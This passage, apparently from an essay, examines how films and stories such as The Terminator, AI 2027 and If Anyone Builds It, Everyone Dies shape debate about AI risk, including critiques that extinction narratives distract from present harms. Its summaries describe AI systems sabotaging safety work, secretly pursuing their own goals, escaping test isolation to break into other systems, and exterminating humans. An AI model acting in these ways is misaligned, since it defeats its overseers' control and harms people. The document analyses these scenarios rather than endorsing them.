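Yudkowsky thinks a film can do damage even if nobody believes it. Journalists asked him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, Steven Spielberg's film about a robot boy. He compares this to asking whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich, since anyone who answers has accepted that those are the only choices. If a discussion starts from *The Matrix*, people ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and who should. They are less likely to consider the many different kinds of mind that someone could build, or how much might depend on the way the first ones start out.

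He has the same objection to the Borg in *Star Trek*, a well-known picture of humans merging with machines. The Borg are people whom machines have absorbed into one cold collective mind. He says that when someone brings up brain–computer interfaces, journalists wonder whether the future will contain these fictional beings, but don't ask why linking a brain to a computer should make anyone less kind.

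Yudkowsky puts the underlying point in terms of information. He calls the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a "100-bit proposition". A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that halves the number of possibilities, so 100 bits are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million trillion trillion. After 98 answers only four candidates would be left, and two more answers would settle the matter. Nearly all the work lies in reducing the enormous list to the short one. Someone who opens by asking whether AIs will put us in capsules has skipped that work and gone straight to the last two questions. (The figure of 100 is an illustration, since nobody has measured how specific the film is.)

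This is a good argument against capsules. It is much weaker against the general idea that machines might get out of control, which takes far fewer bits to specify. skluug points out that people who ask whether the danger from AI is like *The Terminator* want to know whether machines might exterminate humanity, not whether there will be time-travelling assassins. skluug thinks anyone who believes machines could do this should just say yes.

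### Too much fear or too little

Films may make people too afraid of an AI rebellion, an idea whose hold on the imagination doesn't come from evidence. But they may also lead people to expect a visible fight that humans can win. In *The Terminator* the two sides are fairly evenly matched, and the machines never do anything particularly clever. skluug attributes this to the plot, because there would be no film if humans didn't stand a chance. If an AI far more capable than people did turn on them, there might be no war at all. Yudkowsky contrasts the marching robot armies of films with a superintelligence that wins by snapping its "nanotechnological fingers". In that sense, skluug says, the real risk is "worse than Terminator". Viewers who expect armed robots in the street may also expect some warning.

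Bostrom similarly concludes that correcting for good-story bias would shift probability towards the disasters that make the least compelling stories, and might even raise the total probability of disaster. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that AI is safe.

Films may also make the danger look ridiculous. In a 2021 podcast exchange quoted by skluug, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that "crazy sci-fi" had damaged work on AI risk, because people who think of robots with guns are bound to dismiss the whole subject. If she is right, rebellion films have made an AI catastrophe easier to imagine while making some people think it less likely. The filmgoers in Norwich who found *The Day After Tomorrow* vivid but its events impossible reacted in a partly similar way.

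### Whether anyone reasons from films

Yudkowsky partly agrees with the objection that people know the difference between a film and a forecast. He points out that people who had seen the Terminator films did not hide in fallout shelters on August 29, 1997, the day the machines attack in the second film. But he thinks people treat such films less as prophecies than as historical cases. When someone says "suppose we build a very smart AI", someone else objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if talking about a war in a distant country.

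Yudkowsky once caught himself treating events in a novel as real. In a discussion of whether brain–computer interfaces would make people much more intelligent, somebody mentioned a character in Vernor Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* who has very advanced technology but doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised what he was saying. Because the character and his lost hardware were fictional, Yudkowsky could reasonably have said only that Vinge chose to write him that way, which might be slight evidence of what Vinge expected.

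Stories like this show that the mistake happens, but not that it is common. In Kitzinger's research in Britain, most people did not take science fiction films as a simple guide to what was likely, which suggests that the mistake may not be common. Many people who mention Skynet are probably just borrowing an image because it is quicker than explaining why a computer system might resist being switched off.

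Critics of the comparison can be just as imprecise. Piper rejected it partly on the grounds that robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" are absurd. But as skluug points out, neither of the first two films gives hatred as Skynet's motive. Piper seems to have been responding more to the stock story of robots that hate humans than to the film itself.

A fallacy is a faulty inference, so the word is wrong if people draw no conclusion from a film. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky describes the error better, as a mix of anchoring and availability, two habits that can distort a judgment without conscious reasoning. Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Anchoring means staying too close to whatever starting point one happens to have.

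In the best-known experiment on anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at either 15 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, then asked them to estimate it. The median estimate was 25 percent for those who had seen 15 and 45 percent for those who had seen 65. Offering money for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In later experiments of this kind, people usually denied that the irrelevant information had influenced them.

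The reply that audiences know fiction is fiction is much weaker against this version of the argument, because the people in the experiment thought the wheel was random and it still influenced them. But the wheel gave them a number just before they had to estimate one, and a film about killer robots doesn't give viewers a number. Yudkowsky asks how much greater an effect we should expect from an entire book or television show than from a brief anchor, but he cites no experiment that used a book or show. The effect might be greater, or it might be smaller because a two-hour film with a famous actor gives viewers many reminders that it isn't real.

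The evidence on availability is somewhat more relevant. The chapter describes a study in which people's errors about how often different causes of death occur correlated with the coverage in two newspapers, at 0.85 and 0.89. Selective reporting therefore seems to distort people's sense of risk, or at least to accompany the distortion. But newspapers report deaths that happened, so readers have good reason to learn from them. To test whether invented events have the same effect, researchers have to have people imagine or watch an outcome and then judge how likely it is.

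## The view that fiction helps people reason about AI

People who defend fiction as an aid to reasoning think its main use is that it makes an author settle every detail of a plot, though Yudkowsky sees this as the trouble with stories. Someone can easily say that AI might get out of control without deciding who built it, what it wants, who notices and what they do about it. A writer has to decide these things, and may find that one of the steps is much harder to believe than it sounded.

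### Stories as thought experiments

A thought experiment fixes some premises and works out what would follow from them, so it can teach something even if the premises are absurd. AISafety.info uses the story of King Midas, who regrets getting exactly what he wished for, to explain how an AI could follow an instruction to the letter and do something nobody wanted. In Asimov's story "Liar!", a robot that may not harm people finds that telling them the truth and hiding it will both hurt them, which reveals a gap in the rule whether or not readers believe in the robot.

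Rojas (2026), in *Forget Skynet*, argues that HAL is a better warning than the Terminator films. HAL is ordered to give the astronauts accurate information and to hide the purpose of their mission, and it turns on the crew as it tries to do both. Rojas compares this with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests, reached the internet and got into other companies' systems. Of the agents given tasks they apparently couldn't solve, some gave up and others tried increasingly risky methods. The comparison is loose, because HAL had conflicting orders, while these agents had a single task they wouldn't drop. But someone who remembered HAL would at least have been ready for the idea that a machine can do harm without malice.

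Stories can also show how a technology affects ordinary life. Ed Finn, quoted in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says that a good science fiction writer imagines traffic jams as well as cars. Finn founded the Center for Science and the Imagination at Arizona State University, which has commissioned stories about the near future since 2016. In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind* (2025), he says that a well-made story lets readers "feel" a future because it combines anticipation with empathy. For example, a story can show how losing a job to AI changes a clerk's life at home, which a forecast of total job losses might leave out.

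Finn recalls in *Issues in Science and Technology* that he came to this view after long treating *The Terminator* and *I, Robot* as shorthand to introduce the subject before the real discussion began. His university and the think tank New America later started a project to find better stories. New America complains in *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018) that people "keep recycling hopes and fears" from those two works while AI itself moves on. Hudson, Finn and Wylie (2023), in *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence*, likewise start from the gap between the killer robot and the likely near-term effects of AI on policy and society. They interviewed technologists, science fiction writers and other experts, held a workshop to identify the important themes, and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works of science fiction.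 People who defend fiction this way concede a good deal to its critics, since they mostly recommend lesser-known stories.

In *Storylistening* (2021), Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, and Claire Craig, who has worked on science advice for the British government, argue more broadly that governments should treat stories as a kind of evidence, alongside scientific evidence. A story may show how a problem looks from another point of view, how the parts of a situation could affect one another, or which futures people already have in mind, though they don't claim it can prove what will happen. By that standard, *The Terminator* is good evidence of what many people fear, even though it is poor evidence of what AI will do.

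A warning also has to come early to be useful, and a novelist can write one before there is data. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on asteroids. A comet hit Jupiter in 1994, the films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* came out in 1998, and American politicians of both parties supported a search for dangerous asteroids. The comet came first, so it is hard to tell how much the films added. Astronomers could also count asteroids and calculate their orbits, which gave politicians firmer evidence than a film. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other risks.

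### Whether resemblance to a film counts against a claim

If studios would make films about AI rebellion whether or not one was coming, the films are not evidence for or against one. Events in fiction can still happen later, as when people travelled to the moon after centuries of stories about it.

The resemblance might still reveal something about the person making the claim. Someone who expects a machine revolt only because of the films has no good grounds for the belief, though it could still be true and someone else might have better grounds for it.

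skluug suspects that many experts reject the comparison for tactical reasons. People think the plot of *The Terminator* is silly, the experts don't want the risk to seem silly, and so they say that the two are different. skluug finds this dishonest and also thinks it backfires. People find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity in it. An expert who says "it's not like *The Terminator*" and then describes an AI exterminating humanity will leave the audience confused, or suspicious.

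This is persuasive up to a point, but someone who hears a plain "yes, it's like *The Terminator*" may think the comparison also includes the robots and the war.

### Where *The Terminator* is accurate and where it isn't

The film accurately shows the central worry, a very powerful system whose aims conflict with ours. In it, the military trusts the system "to run it all" before anyone understands it. Skynet attacks because people threaten it, which fits what AI researchers call instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. AISafety.info adds that competition makes Skynet's rise hard to avoid, much as a race between companies or countries might with real AI.

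Like Kelsey Piper, the writer Sam Harris has attacked a motive that the film doesn't contain. In a 2018 conversation with Yudkowsky, he dismissed the "Terminator scenario" as a cartoon fear of machines that spontaneously become malicious. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible expects computer chips to defy the laws of physics and acquire a wish to hurt people. skluug suggests that such critics are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which one of the machines' agents compares humanity to a plague.

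The critics have a stronger case about the robot soldiers. AISafety.info considers android killers unlikely because building a killer robot in human form would be "so inefficient". AI could also go wrong in ways that look nothing like the film. Dylan Matthews's Vox article "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier" describes two scenarios by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In one, AI pursues targets that are easy to measure and people gradually lose control of society. In the other, AI systems that have gained influence fail together, and society breaks down.

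Matthews took "influence" to mean influence over people's opinions. Christiano replied that he meant power in general, and that control of the military was a central example. This makes the second scenario rather closer to *The Terminator* than the headline implies. In a comment under skluug's post, a writer who is evidently Matthews admits to not having seen the film in a while.

skluug is right about Skynet's motive, and the critics are right about most of what happens on screen. The comparison suits one kind of disaster, in which a single system quickly becomes dangerous, and is no use for thinking about the gradual kind.

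### *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published *AI 2027*, the best-known recent attempt to forecast AI by telling a story. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI employee who had written a shorter scenario in 2021 that ran to 2026. In it he correctly predicted American export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though he also got many things wrong. Kokotajlo says he had meant to continue that story to artificial general intelligence but "chickened out".

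The work took more than a year. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how companies and governments might respond, and more than 100 people commented on drafts. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

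The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which uses AI to speed up its own AI research. China steals one of its models in February 2027. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work, and a whistleblower tells the press. China is only two months behind, and a committee of officials and company leaders has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

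The story then splits into two endings. In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, which becomes a trusted adviser to the government. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace treaty under which a single new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Consensus-1 secretly serves the two AIs' goals instead of humanity's. For a while people enjoy cures for most diseases and a generous income. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides people are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few months to switch to a safer design, which works, and humans stay in control. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, describe even this ending as an irreversible concentration of power.

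The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then wrote the other to show how things could go better. They say that neither is a recommendation, although they think slowing down is the better choice. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on a podcast about AI risk, Lifland adds that they also wrote two endings because readers of only one might have thought the authors more confident than they were.

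While working on the second ending, the *AI 2027* team tried for some time to write a version in which a few months' pause was not enough to solve the problem but things still ended well. Lifland says they couldn't make it realistic because the plot required too much cooperation between governments. This is probably the best evidence from *AI 2027* that a story can work as a thought experiment, although the team's difficulty believing in such cooperation doesn't show that it is impossible.

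Lifland also has an answer to the complaint that detailed plots are improbable. Suppose that something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. An author who always chooses the likelier outcome will leave it out every time. But the chance that it happens at least once in three years is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 0.67

so a story with no surprises would be misleading too. The difficulty is that this reasoning justifies some surprise or other, and an author still has to pick a particular one. Lifland thinks the specific goals they gave the AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right.

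### Readers and critics

Rodriguez and Cox say that millions of people read the *AI 2027* scenario. US Vice President JD Vance was one of them, according to Axios' *First look* (2026) and to Vance himself, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in 2025 that he had read it. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well. The committee in the story faces the same dilemma. Vance didn't necessarily get his worry about China from *AI 2027*, since American politicians were already talking about a race with China.

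Some of the sharpest criticism concerned the date. One method behind the forecast used the length of the software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length had recently doubled about every four months, and the authors thought that the doublings might get faster. A blogger called titotal objected to the mathematics of such a curve. If each doubling takes, say, 10 percent less time than the one before, the total time for infinitely many doublings is

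4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The curve therefore reaches infinity in 40 months whether AI can now do one-minute tasks or one-week tasks. The assumption about speeding up almost entirely determines the result. Lifland told AXRP that titotal made some good points, which led to changes in the model, but was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting. In late 2025 the authors also corrected a graph on the site because the original curve had not come from their actual model.

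The forecasters also disagreed among themselves, which people who read only the story won't see because it gives one date. FutureSearch (2025), a company that co-wrote the timeline forecast, had expected AI to take about three times as long to outdo the best human programmers as the other forecasters expected.

By the time of publication, 2027 was earlier than the authors' median estimates for artificial general intelligence. They considered it the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028, which was later because the probability trails off over many years. His median had been 2027 when they began, but Lifland says that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so they mostly kept the original timeline. Many readers then fixed on 2027, and Lifland thinks the title was partly to blame.

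The authors have since moved their dates in both directions. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence had moved later, to 2030, and Lifland's was 2035. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for another milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is an AI so good at coding that a company would rather lay off its human programmers than stop using it. The dates became slightly earlier again in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two new methods of estimating them.

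They have also marked their own predictions. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put real progress at about 65 percent of the pace in the story. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent, with mixed results on particular points:

| Prediction for 2026 | The authors' verdict in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI starts to automate coding | Very accurate |
| The best Chinese models are about six months behind | Roughly right |
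| China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power | Still reasonable, though the data are poor |
| China merges its AI projects into one national effort | Apparently hasn't happened |
| The leading company can keep out major criminal hackers | Not yet true of OpenAI or Anthropic |
| The public sees AI as a much more important issue | Their biggest error, at least on the survey they used |

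These are the authors' own marks, and an outsider might be stricter. Still, hardly any film could be marked at all.

*AI 2027* was less successful at starting a debate. It offered prizes for rival scenarios to encourage people who disagreed to write their own. Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared, especially given the attention *AI 2027* received.

### The story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

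Yudkowsky has warned against treating fiction as evidence, but he has also published a story in which AI kills everyone. The story is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A company called Galvanic builds an AI named Sable, which secretly escapes its control. Sable releases a virus that causes cancer, and the survivors come to depend on AI for treatment and labour, then die once Sable no longer needs them.

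The contradiction is smaller than it seems, because Yudkowsky and Soares first argue in the book that a superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, and only then tell the story as one example of how that could happen. They are confident about the outcome but not about the steps leading to it. They compare this to playing chess against a far stronger player, where you can predict that you'll lose but not which moves will be played. AISafety.info similarly advises treating stories as "illustrations rather than arguments". A reader can test whether a story is only an illustration by checking whether the argument is weaker without it.

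On paper, the book keeps its story separate from its argument, but readers don't necessarily do the same. Anyone who found the argument too abstract may be persuaded by Sable's virus, which adds detail but no evidence. Yudkowsky's own essays explain why this can happen. Lifland openly wants a similar effect from *AI 2027*, saying that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument.

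### What makes a scenario useful

A useful scenario lets readers see what it assumes. In *AI 2027*, the AIs start to reason in a form that people can't read. According to a note, the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic" if they kept reasoning in plain English, so readers who doubt that step know how much depends on it. *The Terminator*, which has no reason to explain its assumptions, doesn't give viewers this information.

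Giving a story several endings helps readers reason about AI only if the endings differ on questions people disagree about. Both endings of *AI 2027* follow the same very fast progress, leading company and misaligned AI, and diverge at one committee's vote. Neither shows what would happen if progress stalled. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* covers a wider range, with five scenarios that vary in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off and whether one developer dominates or many compete. Each scenario has two endings and a section on its assumptions.

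*AI 2027* also repeats some patterns from the films. Its American and Chinese AIs give way to one, much as the two computers join forces in *Colossus*. When the interviewer asked how likely a single dominant AI was, Lifland had no strong view and said he had not been thinking about a future with that many AIs. A story has to either kill its characters or spare them, so the extinction in the race ending is a less firm forecast than it looks. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than half, partly because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. Many of his co-authors put it close to half when they wrote the scenario.

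Readers also need to know whether a scenario is a forecast or a proposal. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call their sequel, *AI 2040*, "a recommendation, *not* a prediction". In it, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the group puts the chance of anything like that happening at 5 to 20 percent.

Checkable claims mainly help readers judge the part of the story they cover. *AI 2027* bases its early chapters on measured trends in computing power and test scores, and warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026. Accurate predictions about coding are a reason to trust its other predictions about coding, but they are much weaker evidence about whether Agent-4 would scheme against its makers. Nobody can check the story's prediction of extinction in time for the answer to be useful.

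A warning is even harder to judge, because people may act on it. If governments slow AI down and no disaster follows, the warning may have worked or there may never have been a danger. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* deals with part of this problem by making its dates conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. If AI advances more slowly than that, the dates can't be judged right or wrong.

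## The view that dramatic endings distract from present harms and other voices

Some critics object to stories about machine uprisings, whether or not audiences believe them, because the stories take up attention and money that should go to people whom AI is already harming. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender list many of those harms, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that underpays workers. Contractors also do repetitive and often traumatic work, labelling data so that chatbots don't produce the worst material.

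Present harms fit none of the familiar endings, such as a machine waking up or turning on its makers. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants does some damage to each of thousands of people, most of whom never find out, and it can go on for years without a dramatic event. If editors, donors and politicians choose their subjects partly by how good a story they make, they are more likely to choose killer robots than hiring software.

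Companies may also gain from the drama. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), illustrated with a still from *Terminator 2*, Richard Seymour argues that saying a product could end the world makes it sound very powerful, which attracts investors. Serazio (2026) makes a similar case to Fortune's business readers in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, uses the word "criti-hype" for exaggerated self-criticism that advertises a technology's power.

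The commercial motive is plausible, but it doesn't explain every warning. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about extinction long before companies were selling chatbots. Jones's main example is Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left the AI company Anthropic because he feared that AI would wipe out humanity. A wish to sell AI is unlikely to explain his resignation. Jones's stronger point is that few journalists asked Coxon for evidence in the interviews that followed.

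Most of this criticism is about warnings from people in the industry, and films serve as illustrations. Bender connects the two in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026). She thinks that today's tools are little like the thinking, feeling machines of science fiction, and that companies exploit people's ideas about intelligence to make their products seem more human. It would be hard to measure how much films contribute to investors' enthusiasm.

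### Sociotechnical imaginaries, and strong and weak AI narratives

Unlike films, institutions can fund laboratories and pass laws. Many researchers study institutions' visions of the future using a term from Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, who define sociotechnical imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that depend on advances in science and technology. In other words, many people share the vision, ministries or companies sustain it, and people present it publicly at summits and product launches. China's 2017 plan for AI, in which the government looks forward to an "all-encompassing and ubiquitous intelligent environment", fits the definition well.

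An imaginary is a vision of a future that institutions want, so the ending of *The Terminator* doesn't qualify. But a feared ending can support an imaginary by making the desired future look like the only alternative to disaster. A company that promises to build a safe superintelligence before someone careless builds a dangerous one relies on both the feared future and the desired one.

Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, draw a different line. Strong AI narratives are about machines with human or superhuman minds. Weak AI narratives are about the AI systems people use now, such as translators, voice assistants and face recognition. "Weak" describes the narrowness of the AI and not the influence of the story. Both kinds occur in fiction and outside it:

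| | Fiction | Non-fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | *The Terminator* | A Google engineer's claim in 2022 that the chatbot LaMDA was sentient |
| Weak | *Kimi* | A law on the use of face recognition |

*Kimi* (2022) is a thriller about a woman who reviews recordings from a voice assistant and hears what seems to be a murder. Surveillance and the hidden labour behind AI can therefore drive a film's plot, although *Kimi* is far less well known than *The Terminator*.

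Bory and colleagues think strong narratives get much more public attention than the technology justifies, and they want weak ones at the centre of debate. In one of their examples, Google denied engineer Blake Lemoine's claim that its LaMDA system was sentient and fired him, but his story spread widely. They argue that the story also promoted Google's technology, since LaMDA was apparently good enough to fool one of its own engineers.

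Their distinction has become harder to apply since 2024. They assumed that every existing system was narrow and that strong AI belonged to science fiction. But a news report about the OpenAI models that escaped from their tests in July 2026 describes real systems, as weak narratives do, and is about loss of control, which people associate with strong narratives.

### What 25 scholars thought was missing

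Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars online in the summer of 2020 for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022). The scholars worked in computing, literature, education, AI ethics and other fields, and 16 of them did not identify as male. Chubb and colleagues asked them which AI stories dominate from the public's point of view, how these differ from reality, and which are missing.

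Among examples from science fiction, the scholars mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL in *2001*. They also described stories in which AI solves every problem, and others about Silicon Valley and its billionaires. But surveillance and job losses were also among the dominant stories, and several scholars brought up films about Facebook and the misuse of personal data. This counts against the view that killer robots have crowded out present harms.

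The stories the scholars found missing were often about AI's benefits. Over half wanted to hear more about AI in art and music, and others mentioned teaching, health care, farms, household chores and sorting post. One said that many stories about AI "are going to be boring stories". Others wanted more about injustice. One expected face recognition to bring still more police attention to the communities that police already stop and search most.

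Several scholars have noticed that films tend to hide the people who design and operate the machines, which makes it easy to blame the machines for those people's decisions. This is a good criticism of the genre, but it applies less to *Terminator 2*, in which the heroes track down the engineer whose work will lead to Skynet.

The complaint about voices is partly about who gets to say what AI is for. One scholar with very poor eyesight, who will never be able to drive, was looking forward to self-driving cars, but the scholar's partner distrusts computers and hates the idea. Ibison, in *AI and the power of narratives*, reports a warning from Emma Stone of the Good Things Foundation in Britain that people without basic digital skills will be invisible in the data, the design and the debates. Shifting attention from extinction to present harms might still leave some people out. *How could the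 United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither framing properly captures harms in poorer countries, such as the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before chatbots existed.

Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied researchers' beliefs about AI stories, not the stories themselves. They also asked about the public's point of view, so some of the answers are guesses about other people. Interviews with 25 academics can't establish the paper's conclusion that the dominant narratives "distract and mislead" the public. Some of the interviewees' confident views about the technology have also held up poorly. Almost all of them thought superintelligence belonged more to fiction than to reality, and one called the idea of AI as a threat to jobs or to humanity "absolute nonsense".

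They offer two explanations for the gaps. The first is that new technologies such as electricity often attract extreme stories, which give way to calmer ones as people get used to the technology. The second is that powerful people keep telling the stories that suit them. AI is much more familiar now than in 2020, yet critics were still complaining about extinction talk in late 2026. This fits the second explanation slightly better, but the talk could also have persisted because the danger had grown.

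### Whether extinction headlines reduce concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim that such narratives distract people from present harms in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

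Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines had also distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed.

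| Rating of present harms | First or second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| They are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact would be significant (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the third study. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough for a few to look true by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed statistical significance, and only the 0.18 increase was significant. The third study's figures imply a 95 percent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for impact, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is possible. Participants in every group of that study thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

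The paper's title claims a little more than these results support. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present ones.

A survey is also a lenient test of whether people overlook present harms, because it names harms such as bias or job losses and asks people to rate them. Blake Richards and colleagues, in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argue that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. The distraction they have in mind would happen when an editor fills a front page, a foundation chooses between grants or a legislator decides which bill to write. Hoes and Gilardi did not study those decisions, or the effect of reading headlines about extinction for years. Their control group had presumably grown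 up with stories about killer robots too. And since participants read news, the result may not carry over to films. But the experiments are strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that people who start worrying about extinction stop worrying about bias.

### Evidence about money and laws

The evidence about institutions is weaker. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the critics' argument into four claims: that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet.

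They find little support for any of these. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives have long dominated debates about their own industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played down the risks. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and organisations working on them continued to receive funding.

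Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so he is not a neutral judge. A bigger problem is that nobody knows what would have happened without the extinction talk. ChatGPT increased interest in all aspects of AI, and interest in bias might have grown faster without that talk. Swoboda and colleagues also acknowledge some trade-offs, because removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

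At least one major law, the European Union's AI Act, focuses on present harms. It lists education, public services and border control among its high-risk uses, and Bory and colleagues found no clear reference to strong AI in how it identifies risks.

Warnings about extinction may not be a very good way to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and policy groups, conclude that these warnings have not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, campaigners who rely on extinction may be wasting their own effort more than the public's attention.

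### Whether extreme risks deserve the attention

Calling extinction talk a distraction assumes that the risk is small or that nobody can do much about it. People don't complain that a fire alarm interrupted their meeting if there is a fire. Hanna and Bender make this assumption and defend it partly by arguing that chatbots produce fluent text without any ability to reason. That argument is hard to maintain now that AI agents have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, though being good at mathematics doesn't make a machine dangerous.

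Someone who accepts even the Forecasting Research Institute panel's lower figure for 2100, a 2 percent chance of losing more than a tenth of humanity, would see the priorities differently. A tenth is about 800 million people, and 2 percent of that is 16 million. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a Nature editorial that wanted less talk of an AI doomsday, defends the principle that a worse disaster deserves attention at a lower probability. The principle doesn't settle where extra money should go, because people already know how to reduce some present harms, while more attention to a catastrophe might achieve very little. Some measures would help with both. An essay in TIME points out that independent audits have already exposed bias in face recognition and could also catch a system escaping human control.

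A person can also reject one dramatic forecast without rejecting extreme risk altogether. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) responds to Coxon's televised warning that humanity might not be here in five years. He accepts that AI poses many real risks, but he thinks a constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. The panel's forecasts for 2030 largely support him on the date, but its forecasts for 2100 are much harder to dismiss as a distraction.

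A dramatic ending can even direct attention to a fairly ordinary machine. Richards and colleagues think AI is more likely to cause mass death through a flawed, not very intelligent system, such as one controlling nuclear weapons, than through a superintelligence. Their example in Noema is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which destroys the world without having a mind.

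## Whether stories change beliefs, and for how long

People who think fiction misleads the public about AI and those who think it informs them both assume that stories can change beliefs about the real world. Psychologists have tested this in dozens of experiments, mostly with stories about illness, crime and prejudice. On average, the stories change beliefs modestly. Researchers know much less about why this happens, how long it lasts, and whether it extends to a claim as large as a machine takeover.

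### How absorption might change a belief

Green and Brock argue that readers absorbed in a story, a state they call narrative transportation, have little attention left for anything else, including facts that contradict the story. They also draw on the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's theory that people believe what they read by default and that disbelieving it takes extra effort. Readers look for weak points in an editorial because they expect an attempt at persuasion, but stopping to object to a thriller would spoil their enjoyment. Stories also tend to imply their claims without stating them, which leaves readers with less to object to. Vivid imagery, which makes the events feel like personal experience, and attachment to the characters add to the story's persuasive effect.

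The theory would apply to *The Terminator* roughly as follows. A viewer who is anxious about whether the heroine will escape doesn't stop to ask why a defence network would turn on everyone at once. The viewer sees machines rolling over human skulls and sides with the soldier who explains how the war began. Afterwards, the viewer finds it slightly easier to believe that a computer could turn on people.

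### "Murder at the Mall"

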